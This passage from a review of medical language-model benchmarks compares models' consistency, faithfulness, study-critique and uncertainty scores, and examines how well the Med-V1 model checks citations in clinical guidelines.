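The most thorough test of this kind uses NLI4CT (natural language inference for clinical trials), which pairs reports of breast cancer trials with statements written by experts. A model decides whether the report entails or contradicts each statement. For a competition, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, made 5,000 altered versions of the 500 test statements. ChatGPT wrote most of these and people corrected them. The table shows how one statement was altered.

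| Change | Altered statement | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | The trial's treatment lasts 14 days | entailment |
| Paraphrase | The treatment plan has a duration of 14 days | entailment |
| Same length in other units | The treatment lasts 2 weeks | entailment |
| Definition added | A definition of "lacks energy", then the original statement | entailment |
| Different number | The treatment lasts 3 hours | contradiction |
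| Contradictory rewording | The treatment spans an entire year | contradiction |

They scored the models on two new measures. Let *f* be the model's answer (1 for entailment, 0 for contradiction), *y* an original statement and *x* its altered version. For *N* alterations that keep the correct answer the same,

consistency = (1/*N*) × Σ (1 − |*f*(*y*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*ᵢ)|)

This is the share of harmless changes after which the model keeps its answer, whether or not that answer was right. For *N* alterations that reverse the correct answer,

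faithfulness = (1/*N*) × Σ |*f*(*y*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*ᵢ)|

This is the share of important changes after which the model switches its answer, counting only statements it originally got right. A model that tossed a coin each time would score about 0.5 on both.

| Model | Macro-F1, original statements | Consistency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4, without fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
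| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| DeBERTa-large | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| BioLinkBERT-large | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| SciFive | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.28 |

GPT-4 reversed its answer after 22% of the changes that should have made no difference. SciFive's F1 score on the original statements was only two points below BioLinkBERT's, but SciFive correctly changed its answer after far fewer of the changes that mattered. F1 scores alone would not show this difference.

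The high faithfulness scores may overstate how well the models reason. A change that reverses the correct answer nearly always turns an entailed statement into a contradicted one. A model that answered "contradiction" whenever the wording looked unfamiliar would therefore score well on faithfulness and badly on consistency. Mixtral's scores roughly fit this pattern.

The consistency scores may slightly understate how consistent the models are. Almost half of the harmless changes add a medical definition, which Jullien and colleagues treat as harmless because it is true. A strict reader could object that the trial report doesn't contain the definition and so doesn't entail the whole statement.

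Training on MedNLI did not make a model more consistent on NLI4CT. *DFKI-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) reports that a version of Mistral 7B had a consistency of 0.68 whether it was trained on NLI4CT alone or on MedNLI as well, though adding MedNLI raised faithfulness from 0.75 to 0.78. Jullien and colleagues found that systems with extra training data were 0.062 more consistent on average, but those systems came from different teams and used different models. The DFKI comparison changes only the training data, so it is better evidence about the effect of MedNLI.

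All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do much better, but their MedNLI or PubMedQA scores can't confirm that.

### Can models judge the study itself?

PubMedQA's annotators took each study's results at face value, whereas CareMedEval tests whether a model can criticise a study. Its 534 questions come from real and practice exams for sixth-year medical students in France and cover 37 research articles (Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues, 2025, *CareMedEval dataset*). One question asks for the main limitation of a trial that gave COVID-19 patients plasma from people who had recovered. The options include the number of patients, the choice of outcome and the trial's location in Argentina.

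Most questions have several correct options out of five, and a model gets an exact match only if it picks all of them and no others. GPT-4.1 got an exact match on 49% of questions when it had the full article. Asking it to reason first raised its score to 53%, and the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 54%. Under a marking scheme like the real exam's, which gives partial credit, both models scored 0.71, just above the 0.70 that French students need to pass.

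The models did worst on questions about a study's limitations, and next worst on statistics. They did best on identifying a study's design and on general methodology. This pattern is plausible because authors usually state that a trial was randomised but may not mention its most serious flaw. But a study's "main" limitation is partly a matter of opinion. The real exams also have no official answer key, so Bonzi and colleagues worked out the answers themselves with help from a general practitioner. The models received no figures, which must have lowered their statistics scores.

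Removing the article lowered exact-match scores by only 5 to 15 points, so GPT-4.1 would still have got at least a third of the questions right without reading the study. Some answers follow from general knowledge of research methods, and the models may have seen some of the articles in training. CareMedEval tests a skill that PubMedQA leaves out, but on both benchmarks a model can often answer correctly without the evidence.

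CliniFact, introduced in *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025), is closer to PubMedQA. It contains 1,970 claims derived from the results of 992 clinical trials and linked to publications about those trials. The labels come from the trials' hypothesis tests on their main outcomes rather than an annotator's reading of an abstract, which removes one source of label noise. But a badly designed trial can still produce a significant result, so a model can do well on CliniFact without judging the trial's quality.

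The small classifier BioBERT scored 80.2% on CliniFact and beat the generative models, probably because it was trained on the task rather than because it reasons better about medicine. Mistral-7B also benefited from training on the task when it beat GPT-4 on PUBHEALTH.

### Do models know when to hold back?

Chen and colleagues found that 51 of their 56 medical benchmarks don't test how a model handles uncertainty. Labels such as "maybe" and "neutral" partly test this, but they don't show whether a model adjusts its confidence by the right amount when it is given new information.

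Medical schools use the script concordance test to assess clinical reasoning. A student reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis, receives one more piece of information, and rates how much less or more likely it makes the diagnosis, on a scale from −2 to +2. The score depends on how closely the ratings match those of a panel of experts. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2025 study that tested ten leading models on 750 such questions. The models did much worse than on multiple-choice exams. They chose −2 and +2 too often and seldom chose 0, which means that the new information makes no difference.

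A second study in the same review tested 21 models on 29 invented cases. The models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at the early stages, when they tended to settle on one explanation while several were still possible. Scores based only on the final answer would not have shown this weakness.

Jiang and colleagues also report a more favourable result from a 2026 study that compared a model with several hundred doctors, partly on real emergency cases. The model matched or beat the doctors at reasoning under uncertainty from written information. So there is good evidence that some models can reason well about patients, but it comes from tests designed to measure that, not from PubMedQA or MedNLI.

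### Checking the citations in clinical guidelines

Researchers can also apply a model to a real task and check its findings. Jin, Fang and colleagues did this with Med-V1, the small model that averages about 73% on MedFact-Bench. They collected 6,152 clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025 and extracted about 57,000 statements that each cite a single article. They then used Med-V1 to assess whether each cited article supported the statement, based on the article's title and abstract.

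| Med-V1's judgement | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Strong or partial support | 54% |
| Neutral | about 41% |
| Partial contradiction | 3% (about 1,600) |
| Strong contradiction | 2% (about 1,100) |

Jin, Fang and colleagues reviewed 100 of the contradictions, 50 partial and 50 strong. They confirmed 28 as misattributions in one version of the paper and 32 in another. More than half of these concerned how well a treatment works. One guideline listed a 32% reduction in the risk of blood clots with the drug enoxaparin, but the cited abstract gives rates of 2.5% with the drug and 4% with a placebo, a reduction of 37.5%. This error is fairly harmless because it slightly understates the drug's benefit. Another guideline cited a paper as evidence that childhood obesity is a leading risk factor for heart and metabolic disease. In that paper, the association was weak and in the opposite direction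 after adjustment for body mass index.

A misattribution doesn't make the guideline's statement false, because other studies may support it.

The remaining 68 to 72 cases were not all the model's fault. The reviewers sorted them into four groups:

- **Bad claims:** the extracted sentence was too vague or incomplete to check.
- **Not enough information:** the abstract lacked the necessary detail, which the full article might contain.
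- **Model errors:** the abstract did support the statement, and Med-V1 misjudged it.
- **Other explanations.**

A model with a respectable benchmark score can be wrong about most of the contradictions it reports, because real contradictions are rare in guidelines. Suppose that 1,000 of the 57,000 statements contradict their sources, and that a checker catches 800 of them but also wrongly flags 3.4% of the other 56,000, or about 1,900 statements. Only 30% of its warnings will be right, although it has judged 96% of all the statements correctly. Contradictions are far more common in the benchmarks (a third of MedNLI's pairs and a third of PubMedQA's labelled questions), so accuracy on them does not reveal this problem.

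Med-V1 is still useful for deciding which statements people should check first. If about 30% of its reported contradictions are real, the 2,700 flagged statements contain roughly 800 misattributions, and an editor would find one for every three or four flagged statements checked. If 2% of all statements were misattributions, an editor picking statements at random would have to check about 50 to find one. Ruling out a false alarm takes only the few minutes needed to look up an abstract. But the tool shouldn't correct guidelines on its own, because most of its corrections would be wrong.

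Med-V1 also can't show that a guideline is free of errors. Jin, Fang and colleagues didn't review a sample of the statements it left unflagged, so nobody knows how many misattributions it missed. Some could be among the 41% it rated neutral, where the guideline may cite the wrong paper.

### The case for simple benchmarks

A model can answer PubMedQA's 500 test questions in minutes, and a program can mark the answers without a doctor's help. Alaa and colleagues strongly criticize medical benchmarks, but they expect simple ones to remain the easiest way to evaluate new models. To find out whether a model improves care, researchers usually have to install it in a health system, which few can do. Simulated patients are an alternative, but a simulation is also an artificial test that needs validating.

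The results are also comparable over time. BioBERT in 2019 and Gemini 3 Pro in 2026 had the same kind of abstract and the same three answers to choose from, so we can be confident that models have improved at this task. Most of the more realistic tests are only a year or two old and have no such record.

A simple test also makes failures easier to diagnose. When a system that searches for studies, reads them and advises a patient gets something wrong, it can be hard to tell which step failed. The standard PubMedQA test supplies the right abstract, so a wrong answer can't be due to a failed search.

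Judging whether a text supports a statement is also useful outside these benchmarks. Researchers already use it to check other evaluations. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis* (2026), for example, describes using clinical NLI models to confirm that reworded patient descriptions still mean the same thing. Citation checking needs the same skill. When Jin, Fang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to answer medical questions with references in standard formats, Med-V1 classified 45% to 53% of the references that matched a real article as not supporting the claim. The true figure may be lower, since Med-V1 was given only abstracts and makes mistakes.

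Some of PubMedQA's weaknesses as a test of medical reasoning matter much less for citation checking. A citation checker can judge whether Sakamoto and colleagues' abstract supports a sentence about statins without knowing about the STICS trial. It needs to read that one abstract correctly, which PubMedQA tests directly.
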